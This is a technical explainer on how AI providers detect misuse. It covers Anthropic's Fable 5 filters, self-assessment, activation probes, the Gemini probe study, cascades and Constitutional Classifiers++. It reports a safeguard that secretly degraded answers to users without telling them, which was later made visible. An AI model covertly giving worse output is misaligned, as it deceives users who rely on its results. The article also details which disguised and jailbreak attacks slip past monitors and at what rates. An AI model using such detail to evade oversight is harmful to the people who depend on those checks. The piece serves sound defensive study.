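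The boundary between the two middle categories also depends on what other companies release. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find, while letting defenders find and fix the rest. As other models improve, some requests should move from the second category to the third, so Anthropic will have to update the filter even if its own model stays the same.

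Anthropic made the filter stricter than the table requires. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests, so Anthropic set them to also block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the system handed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user could still get an answer. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, API customers also received a machine-readable code, which let them tell their own users about the switch. When the classifier is wrong, this fallback inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal would, but it is safe only if the weaker model can't give an attacker much help with the same request.

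Anthropic reported early on that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the switch on average, a figure Tech Jacks Solutions also reports. That figure includes both dangerous requests and false alarms, and the rate could be much higher among people who ask about security or biology. At launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch for Understanding AI's reporter.

In *The safety penalty*, a post on the Cisco Talos security blog, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models hamper security teams responding to live attacks. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so blocks on that work would be false positives by Anthropic's own standard. A team in the middle of an attack also can't wait for an appeal.

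One of Fable 5's safeguards originally gave worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing a competing frontier model, without telling the user. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's results, and within days Anthropic made the safeguard visible to users. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Keeping a safeguard secret gives attackers less to learn from, but it also prevents honest users from correcting for answers they don't know were made worse.

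A filter can improve considerably after launch. Fable 5, for example, initially blocked almost all biology questions. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes cut biology-related switches to the fallback model by about 85% in testing. Requests that were still flagged went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

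Raising the threshold would also have reduced the switches, but the classifier would have missed more attacks. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error if the classifier learns to separate cases it used to confuse. Anthropic says that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. That is less precise than the 85%, so it is uncertain how much protection the new version gave up, if any. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

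### Letting the model judge its own conversation

A separate classifier has to read the whole conversation again, which takes a lot of compute if the classifier is large and the conversation long. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less compute and that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and explains the verdict in a sentence.

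The saving comes from the KV cache. While a model processes text, its attention modules compute two vectors for each token, called a key and a value, which they use again when processing later tokens. The serving software stores these vectors so the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for every new token. When the assessment instruction arrives, the cache already holds the conversation's keys and values.

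Suppose a conversation is 10,000 tokens long and the instruction and assessment together take 100. A second copy of the model would have to process more than 10,000 tokens to judge the conversation, while self-assessment would process only about 100. Even a separate classifier a tenth of the model's size would need about ten times as much compute as self-assessment. These figures are rough because writing a token uses hardware less efficiently than reading one. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the work, reports under 2% added compute in real traffic.

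On Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between the two methods, so they leave out harm that both missed. 凤凰网 adds that Claude learned to write the assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and may have picked up that model's blind spots.

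Anthropic uses the flags for review rather than to block replies, where a false positive rate of 1% would be high. According to 凤凰网, it groups the flags by organisation every night. Accounts with several serious flags in a day go to the safety team.

Grouping flags by account removes many false alarms. If each harmless conversation had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an account with ten conversations a day would get three or more flags on about one day in 9,000. But in practice, false alarms aren't independent. A toxicologist may ask similar questions all day and get a flag for each, so a reviewer still has to look at the conversations.

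The method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. According to 凤凰网, one API customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Larger models are better at the task. In a test of four sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a 1% false positive rate.

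*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that the model judging the conversation is the one that just answered. If a jailbreak has persuaded Claude to help, it may also persuade Claude that the conversation was harmless. A small separate filter understands less, but it is isolated from whatever convinced the main model.

There is some evidence against the objection. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that models often answer questions they correctly label as harmful when asked to classify them. Claude 3.7 did so in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than half. A model that answers a harmful request can therefore still recognise it as harmful when asked, and Anthropic has trained Claude specifically to do this.

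Self-assessment is less effective against skilled attackers. When Anthropic tested it as a live block, it reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Attackers who see a block can adjust and try again, which is part of the reason for keeping the assessments hidden. The objection therefore seems right about determined attackers but much weaker about most misuse, where nobody has tried to fool the judge. It would also apply to a model that deceives its users on purpose, since such a model could also give a false assessment. Self-assessment works best alongside an independent filter, as O’Shei also recommends.

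An API customer can copy the basic idea by sending the conversation back to the same model with an instruction to assess it at the end, storing the answer, and leaving the extra exchange out of the history. However, the customer can't train the closed model to give better assessments, and the model may no longer have the hidden reasoning behind its reply. If the conversation is harmful, the provider's own filters may also block the assessment request.

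The customer doesn't get the full saving either, because the provider owns the cache and sets the price for using it. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. If the discount were 90%, rereading a 2,000-token conversation would cost as much as 200 new tokens. A separate filter would still be cheaper if its model cost less than a tenth as much per token as the main model. A small separate model is therefore likely to be the better first purchase for customers of the most expensive models, who could reserve self-assessment for long conversations that the small model struggles to follow.

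## Training a probe on the model's activations

A probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed, while a separate text classifier has to process the conversation again. If each activation vector has 8,000 numbers, a simple probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations to score a token. A separate classifier with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. However, only a party that can read the activations can install a probe.

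### From labelled prompts to a score

The first step is to collect prompts and label them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples.

GPT-4o's first examples relied too much on particular words, so a probe trained on them might have learned to detect the word "emergency" rather than the kind of situation described. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4o for a range of situations first, and then for messages about each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a simple classifier that only counted words, and removed the examples it classified most easily.

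The operator then runs the model on every prompt and records the activations at one layer. McKenzie and colleagues compared layers on held-out data and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used the layer halfway through the model. They recommend saving the activations to disk so that researchers can try many probe designs without rerunning the model.

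The third step is to fit the classifier. A linear probe has one learned number for each entry of the activation vector. Write w for these learned numbers and x_t for the activations at token t. The product w·x_t multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, which gives the token a score. In the simplest version, the score of the whole text is the mean over its n tokens:

score = (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n) / n

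Training starts with arbitrary values of w and adjusts them, along with a constant b that the probe adds to every score. The sigmoid function turns score + b into a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes this number towards 1 for harmful examples and towards 0 for harmless ones, using the same cross-entropy term as the text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The main model's weights don't change.

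Finally, the operator uses harmless traffic to set the probe's threshold, as for a text filter. The threshold shouldn't default to 0.5, even though the probe's output looks like a probability. McKenzie and colleagues' probes consistently gave lower scores for stakes than GPT-4o did, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed cases that a lower one would have caught.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

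Averaging works badly when a long text contains only a short harmful passage. Suppose that each activation vector has just two numbers, that training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = 0, and that the system flags any text scoring above 1. A harmful passage of three tokens might give these scores:

| Token | Activations | w·x |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 2) | 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Second | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 |
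| Third | (2, 1) | 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 |

The mean is 2, so the system flags the passage. If the same three tokens are in the middle of a document with 297 harmless tokens that score −1 each, the scores add up to 6 − 297 = −291. The mean falls to −0.97, and the system misses the harmful passage.

One solution is to take the highest token score instead of the mean. The document then scores 3, but so does a harmless document in which a single odd word happens to score 3. A rolling window is a compromise. It averages the scores of a few neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest of those averages. With a window of three tokens, the results are:

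| Text | Mean | Maximum | Best window of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage alone | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmful passage in a 300-token document | −0.97 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless 300-token document with one odd word | −0.99 | 3 | 0.33 |

Only the rolling window gets all three right. Using the maximum causes more false alarms as texts get longer. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 59% of the time.

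Another way to give neighbouring tokens more influence is to use an exponential moving average, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. At each token, the average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average, and the text's score is the highest value the average reaches. Anthropic's later production probe averages over a sliding window and then, according to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), gives higher-scoring windows more weight instead of taking only the highest.

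An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. It has two learned vectors: v scores each token, as w does in a linear probe, and q determines the token's weight in the average:

score = sum of exp(q·x_t) × (v·x_t) / sum of exp(q·x_t)

McKenzie and colleagues show how this works on a prompt about laundering money. The words "money" and "launder" receive high scores and high weights, so the whole prompt scores high. If other words had received most of the weight, the probe could have missed the prompt.

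Attention inside a language model gets more expensive per token as the text grows, because each new token draws on all the earlier ones. An attention probe doesn't have this problem. Kramár and colleagues show that the software only needs to keep the current average and the total weight so far. When a token arrives, the update is

new average = old average + β × (the token's score − old average)

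where β is the new token's share of the total weight. The software can then discard the token's activations, so the cost per token stays the same however long the text is.

### High-stakes conversations and bioweapons

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six datasets that differed considerably from the synthetic training examples. The datasets included harmful requests, medical records, mental-health discussions and conversations in which a model used tools. GPT-4o labelled the data. People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time, more often than they agreed with one another.

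The best probes reached an average AUC above 0.91, about the same as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion weights. But AUC covers all thresholds, including many that would cause too many false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be good enough to block replies on its own, but the probe could help choose which conversations to review more closely.

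Attention probes and simple averages worked better in this study than a maximum or a rolling window, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. For example, a medical question may sound routine on its own but be high-stakes because the user said earlier that the patient is a baby. The best way to combine scores depends on what the probe is meant to find, so a probe for a single harmful request in a long document may need a different method.

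Some of the probe's errors came from individual words. It gave a high score to a message from someone who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery and wondered whether that was wrong. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the score fell below the threshold. The tone of a prompt, or harmless text around it, could also cause the probe to miss high stakes.

Adding 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used raised its average AUC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. The probe then outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. However, the researchers did not train the competing language models on the same examples, so some of the probe's advantage may come from the extra data.

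Cunningham and colleagues studied the narrower problem of detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes. The moving-average probe did slightly better than a classifier that costs 2% as much to run as the main model, but worse than one that costs 9% as much. The researchers use 0.1% as an illustrative figure for the probe's cost. If the main model costs $1 million a month to run, the probe would add about $1,000 and the 2% classifier about $20,000. The true costs are not public because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential.

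The probe that averaged its scores over all tokens did worse than even the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The researchers trained this probe exactly as they trained the moving-average probe, and the two differed only in how they combined the token scores afterwards. An operator with a disappointing linear probe should therefore try another way of combining scores before collecting more data.

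Cunningham and colleagues tested an option between a probe and a separate classifier. They retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier and shared the rest of the computation with the main model. This performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% of the main model's compute, but it used only 4% in an illustrative calculation.

The test prompts included 2,500 successful attacks from Anthropic's earlier red-teaming, but the attackers had targeted different models and knew nothing about the probes. The results show that a probe can recognise attacks designed to beat other models, which is easier than stopping people who are trying to beat the probe.

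### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a probe that would work in a real product. They chose cyberattacks because harmful requests in this area closely resemble requests for ordinary security work and programming. The probe reads only the user's prompt, so it can act before the model replies.

The researchers deliberately made the test data different from the training data, since real users will always send things that a training set doesn't cover. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. The harmless training prompts came from one Google product and the harmless test prompts from another. The test set also had three kinds of attack that were missing from training:

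- long prompts that combined a harmful request with large amounts of code
- known jailbreaks applied to harmful requests
- attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise their purpose

The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An automated check confirmed that the model's replies to the rewritten attacks were still harmful, so the rewriting had not made the requests harmless.

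To compare classifiers with a single number, the researchers gave each kind of error a weight:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| False alarm on ordinary traffic | 50 |
| Missed attack | 5 |
| False alarm on a harmless security question | 2 |

One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. These weights suit a product where attacks are very rare, but they mean that a classifier with a weighted error of 2% or 3% can still miss a large share of attacks.

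The researchers selected a probe that combines attention with a rolling window. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations. The probe then uses ten pairs of q and v vectors to compute weighted averages within windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest averages. The researchers compared it with other probes and with Gemini models prompted to classify the text. All figures below are percentages.

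| Classifier | Weighted test error | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.06 | 20.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.42 | 33.87 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 2.38 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 35.50 |
| Rolling-window attention probe, scored by single-token maxima | 2.50 | 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.73 | 22.97 |
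| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 2.53 | 0.1 | 1.72 | 4.76 | 27.61 |
| Selected probe | 2.64 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 | 42.46 |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 3.53 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.88 | 43.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.41 | 41.76 |
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 6.18 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.13 | 47.56 |

The linear probe missed 99.13% of the long attacks, for the reason the toy example shows. The attention probe trained on short prompts missed 87.88%. It can give important tokens more weight, but the combined weight of hundreds of thousands of unimportant tokens is still large. The selected probe missed only 3.03%, although its training data included no long prompts. One probe that took maxima without a window missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

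An operator can also solve the problem by training on long prompts, but this is expensive. If a model's activations at one layer contain 8,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, a million-token prompt produces 16 gigabytes of them. The activations for a few thousand such prompts won't fit in the memory of the machines that train the probe, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. Kramár and colleagues found that this made training 22 times as expensive. The resulting probe had a weighted error of 2.38%, slightly lower than the selected probe's 2.64%.

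The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently produced designs that take maxima. The best design had a weighted error of 2.53%. The search scored candidates partly on long prompts, so this design's result on long attacks is a less strict test than the selected probe's.

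In the results table, the rolling-window probe scored by maxima has an error of 2.50%, which is lower than Flash Lite's but higher than Flash's and Pro's. These figures don't support the researchers' statement that the probe outperforms all the language models. They selected the version with an error of 2.64% instead because its results varied less between training runs.

The ranking also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. The researchers first set it to 1. With thresholds chosen for that weight, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But the probe missed 69.61% of the rewritten attacks, so it was better only for an operator who cares much more about false alarms than about missed attacks. The researchers later raised the weight to 5 because the share of missed attacks was extremely high.

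With the final weights, the selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks and Flash missed 20.65%. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, missing 2.41% against Flash's 8.74%. A probe can therefore recognise familiar attacks well and still do much worse than a language model when someone disguises the request in a new way. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not greatly reduce how often attackers succeed when they adapt to the defence.

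For most designs, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting values and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. This lowered weighted error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical run, while the best design beat the plain linear probe by about 4 points. Time spent on the design is therefore likely to reduce error more than time spent on repeated training.

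Kramár and colleagues say these findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The study doesn't report how often the deployed probes flag real traffic or what happens after a flag, so its error rates describe only the experiments.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A probe is cheap, and a language model is better at recognising disguised attacks. A cascade can combine them by using the language model only when the probe is unsure. Kramár and colleagues' version has two thresholds:

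- If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmful.
- If the score is in between, a language model decides.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers first imagined sending every prompt to the language model. They then sorted the prompts by probe score and reassigned them to the probe from both ends of the list, starting where this added the least error per call saved. Some of these steps reduced the error, because the probe was right about some prompts that the language model got wrong.

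The best cascade with Flash had a lower weighted error than either Flash or the probe alone, at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. The study gives two figures for the share of prompts that went to Flash, 8% and about 3%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the lower error. Flash was a better second stage than Pro at every level of cost.

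Earlier cascades support the same conclusion. McKenzie and colleagues sent the prompts with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged the probe's score with the language model's. With a fine-tuned language model of 8 billion weights, checking 40% of the prompts this way worked as well as using that model on all of them.

Cunningham and colleagues used only one threshold and sent everything above it to an expensive classifier. The cost of such a system is

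total cost = probe cost + f × classifier cost

where f is the share of harmless prompts that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the classifier costs 100%, and the probe passes on 5% of prompts, the total is 5.1%. The researchers found that a cascade could cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss of performance.

A false alarm from the probe does little harm in a cascade, because it only triggers a second check. The operator can therefore set the lower threshold low enough to catch many more attacks than a probe could when blocking prompts on its own. But attacks that score below that threshold never reach the language model that does the second check, so an attacker who can reliably fool the probe gets past the whole system, however good that model is.

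### Keeping a probe working

A probe works only on the model that produced its training activations. Another model may use vectors of a different length, and even if the length is the same, the numbers will represent different things. A company that replaces its model therefore has to record new activations, train a new probe and set a new threshold. It can reuse the labelled prompts, though it needs new replies if the probe also runs on the model's output.

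*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes a way to avoid some of this work when moving a probe from one model to another. The researchers run the same 300 to 600 example texts, called anchors, through both models. They then describe each new text by its similarity to every anchor, measured as the angle between their activations. A probe trained on these angles in one model can work on the other without any labels from the second model.

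Such probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance performance on average. For example, a probe with an AUC of 0.90 is 0.40 above chance, so keeping 85% of that would give an AUC of 0.84. On one dataset of harmful conversations, the AUC fell from about 0.95 on the original model to 0.86 on others. The method can fail even when a probe trained directly on the new model would work well, so an operator still needs some labelled examples to check the result.

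*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates each model's activations into a shared format. Across four models, a single set of probes worked as well as probes trained separately for each model, with an average AUC of 0.966, compared with 0.963 for the separate probes. The researchers could also run the same probes on a newly added model without refitting them.

Smaller changes to a model can also worsen a probe's performance. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, updated the models and tested the old probes again. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in at most about 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and about one probe in seven ended up with an AUC below 0.70.

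How much an update damaged a probe depended on what the probe was trained to detect. Across all the updates, probes for private information had a large drop in performance in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. An operator with several probes should therefore test each one after an update.

Duan found that the information was usually still in the activations, but in a form that the old probe could no longer read correctly. Duan fixed this by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model and fitting a mapping from the new activations to the old ones. The old probe could then read the translated activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUC or reaching an AUC of 0.70. The method requires the operator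 to have kept the old model, or at least its activations on a suitable set of prompts.

A model with unchanged weights can produce slightly different activations for the same input. Serving software processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the machine adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Changing the format in which the software stores numbers can also alter the activations slightly.

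In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how often a probe's verdicts changed when the batch size and number format were varied for three models. When the probe read the end of a fixed prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. When it read generated text, 12.9% of verdicts changed by the twentieth generated token if the model had written different words, but only about 0.15% changed if the words were the same.

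The text diverges because two possible next tokens sometimes have almost equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may be different. The probe remains reliable, but it is classifying a different text. The divergence hardly affects a probe that reads only prompts, such as the one in the Gemini study. If a probe reads replies, an operator investigating a flag should look at the stored reply, because running the prompt again may produce a different one. Khatri tested sentiment and spam detection, where the two classes are fairly easy to separate, so classifications of subtle misuse may change more often.

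When a new kind of misuse appears, the operator may have seen only a few examples of it. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with one to ten positive examples (examples of what the probe should detect). Using all the available negative examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of positives and negatives, and raised the AUC by about 0.05 on spam and on dishonest answers. With 50 or more positive examples, the advantage almost disappeared.

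Having a language model write extra positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the language model's style. Spam is much easier to recognise than a carefully disguised request for help with a cyberattack.

An operator could use this approach to get a first probe running soon after discovering a new kind of attack. But measuring how well the probe works takes more examples than training it. Until the operator has more examples, it should use the probe to choose conversations for review, not to block them.

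## Combining probes with text classifiers

An operator could add a probe to a text classifier just to save money, but it is harder to tell whether the probe also adds information. A model computes its activations from its weights and its input text, so a probe can't detect anything about a user's request that isn't in that text. It may still pick out the harmful part more easily than a text classifier does. Activations also depend on the model itself, so they may reveal things that its replies don't, such as whether it is lying.

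The best-documented combination is *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026. Anthropic's researchers built the system in stages and had people attack each version, so the results give a rough measure of each change's benefits and drawbacks.

### Reading prompts and replies together

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and attackers found ways to make the prompt and reply in a harmful exchange each look harmless by itself. These attacks also made the model's answers worse. One attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74% to 32%, while another cut it only to 49%. This difference worried the researchers because it suggests that a persistent attacker could find a method that harms the answers even less.

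The researchers replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first and then, as the model writes, scores each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. The KV cache keeps these repeated checks from taking too much compute. The existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked on whole exchanges, so the researchers didn't have to train one specially. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, which had used a smaller model to check replies.

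The next version was a cascade of two text classifiers. A small one screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a classifier three times its size, which the researchers had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. In the final version, a linear probe on the guarded model's activations replaced the small classifier as the first screen.

### Training a probe to score unfinished replies

The probe uses activations from every layer of the model, joined into one long vector for each token. In tests on earlier attacks, it let about 1.4% through, and probes that used fewer layers did worse.

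Reading activations from every layer produces a lot of data. Kramár and colleagues recommended saving activations to disk, but they used only one layer. Anthropic's researchers found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to move them in and out of storage. They also trained several probe designs at once on the same activations.

A harder problem was that each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it arrives. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would label the opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing the probe's estimate towards 50% even though the opening is harmless in both.

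The researchers changed the training loss in two ways. They averaged the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, and they gave more weight to positions where that average was high. Write a_t for the average at token t, and y for the label of the whole exchange:

weight at t = exp(a_t) / sum of exp(a) over all positions

loss = sum over t of (weight at t) × cross-entropy(y, sigmoid(a_t))

In a made-up example of this effect, a harmful exchange has 100 opening positions with an average score of −4 ("almost certainly harmless"), followed by 20 positions with a score of 2 ("probably harmful"). The probe's scores are correct for both parts.

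| | Share of weight on the opening | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every position counts equally | 83% | 3.37 |
| Weights from the formula | 1.2% | 0.17 |

With equal weights, the high loss would raise the probe's scores on the harmless opening. The formula mostly avoids this.

The same weights penalize false alarms heavily. If a harmless exchange has 119 positions at −4 and one at 2, the position at 2 gets 77% of the weight. This suits a system that checks replies as the model writes them, because one flag is enough to stop a reply. Averaging over 16 tokens makes such flags rarer, as any rolling window does. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number.

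Either change improved the probe, and using both worked best. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks they had not used in training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe beat the smaller text classifier and almost matched the one built from Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless science questions, which is a reason to require a second check before refusing anything the probe flags.

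### How the production system decides

The production system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores each exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two results:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are logits, so they can be positive or negative. Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final score is above 0. If the classifier gives −2 and the probe gives 1, the final score is −0.35 and the reply continues. If the probe gives 3, the final score is 0.75 and the system stops the reply, even though the classifier scored it as harmless. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, the language model alone decides uncertain cases.

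The researchers kept the probe because, in their tests, averaging its score with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's let fewer attacks through than using either alone or averaging the two text classifiers. They chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to measure the results, which makes the figures slightly too favourable. This probably matters little, because equal weights did nearly as well.

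Another operator shouldn't copy the weights 0.55 and 0.45. If its probe produced scores twice as large, the same formula would give the probe twice the influence. The operator would have to fit the weights to its own classifiers and check them again whenever a new main model requires a new probe.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, in which it scores real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. More than 99% of the escalated exchanges would therefore have continued normally.

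### What each version cost

| System | Guarded model | Relative compute | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

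The 3.5% is a share of the old classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running the guarded model. Anthropic puts the filters' cost at roughly 1% of the model's for traffic to Claude Opus 4. At that rate, a company that spends $1 million a month on its model would pay about $10,000 for the filters, compared with $237,000 at the overhead of the first Constitutional Classifiers.

The researchers estimate what such a probe would cost on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They count two operations per activation and assume 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

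2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token

A text classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with 5,376 activations each, so the probe needs about 667,000 operations, and the text classifier needs 12,000 times as many. The dimensions assumed earlier gave a ratio of 21,000, but they included only 4,096 activations per layer. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) refers to an activation numbered 4,916 in the same model, so a layer must have more than that. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion.

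In a cascade, the cheap first stage matters more than one might expect, because it runs on everything. Count the cost of running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on all traffic as 1. The two cascades then cost:

| First stage | Cost of first stage | Cost of second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier a third of the size, 10% escalated | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.433 |
| Probe, 5.5% escalated | almost 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

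The small text classifier accounts for 77% of the first total, so halving the share of traffic it escalates would reduce that total by only about 12%. Replacing the classifier with a probe reduces the total by a factor of 7.9, which matches the ratio between 27.8 and 3.5 in Anthropic's figures.

Some of the savings did not come from the probe or the cascade. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer second-stage model and faster software had already cut that classifier's compute by a factor of about three. The cascade and the probe together account for the remaining factor of about 14.

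The refusal rates are less impressive than the costs. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase from its 2025 study. Measured against the old system's rate of 0.073% in the newer comparison, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses about 140 more exchanges per million than the cascade of text classifiers. The four rates come from different periods and from traffic to different models, so small differences between them may have nothing to do with the classifiers.

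An API customer can't install a probe, but may be able to use a small text classifier as a cheap first stage instead. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small text model to detect reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a high score on a task without properly doing it. The detector reached an AUC of 0.947, and a language model that judged the same records reached 0.951 at about ten thousand times the cost. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 83% of the cases and the language model caught 71%. With a first stage this cheap, nearly all of a cascade's cost would again come from the exchanges it escalates.

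However, that study did not test requests reworded to get past the detector. A customer that wants a very small first stage should therefore test it on such requests before relying on the saving.

### Thirteen failures, then one

For each version, Anthropic paid people to look for a jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

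| System | High-risk failures | Queries | Failures per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe plus text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

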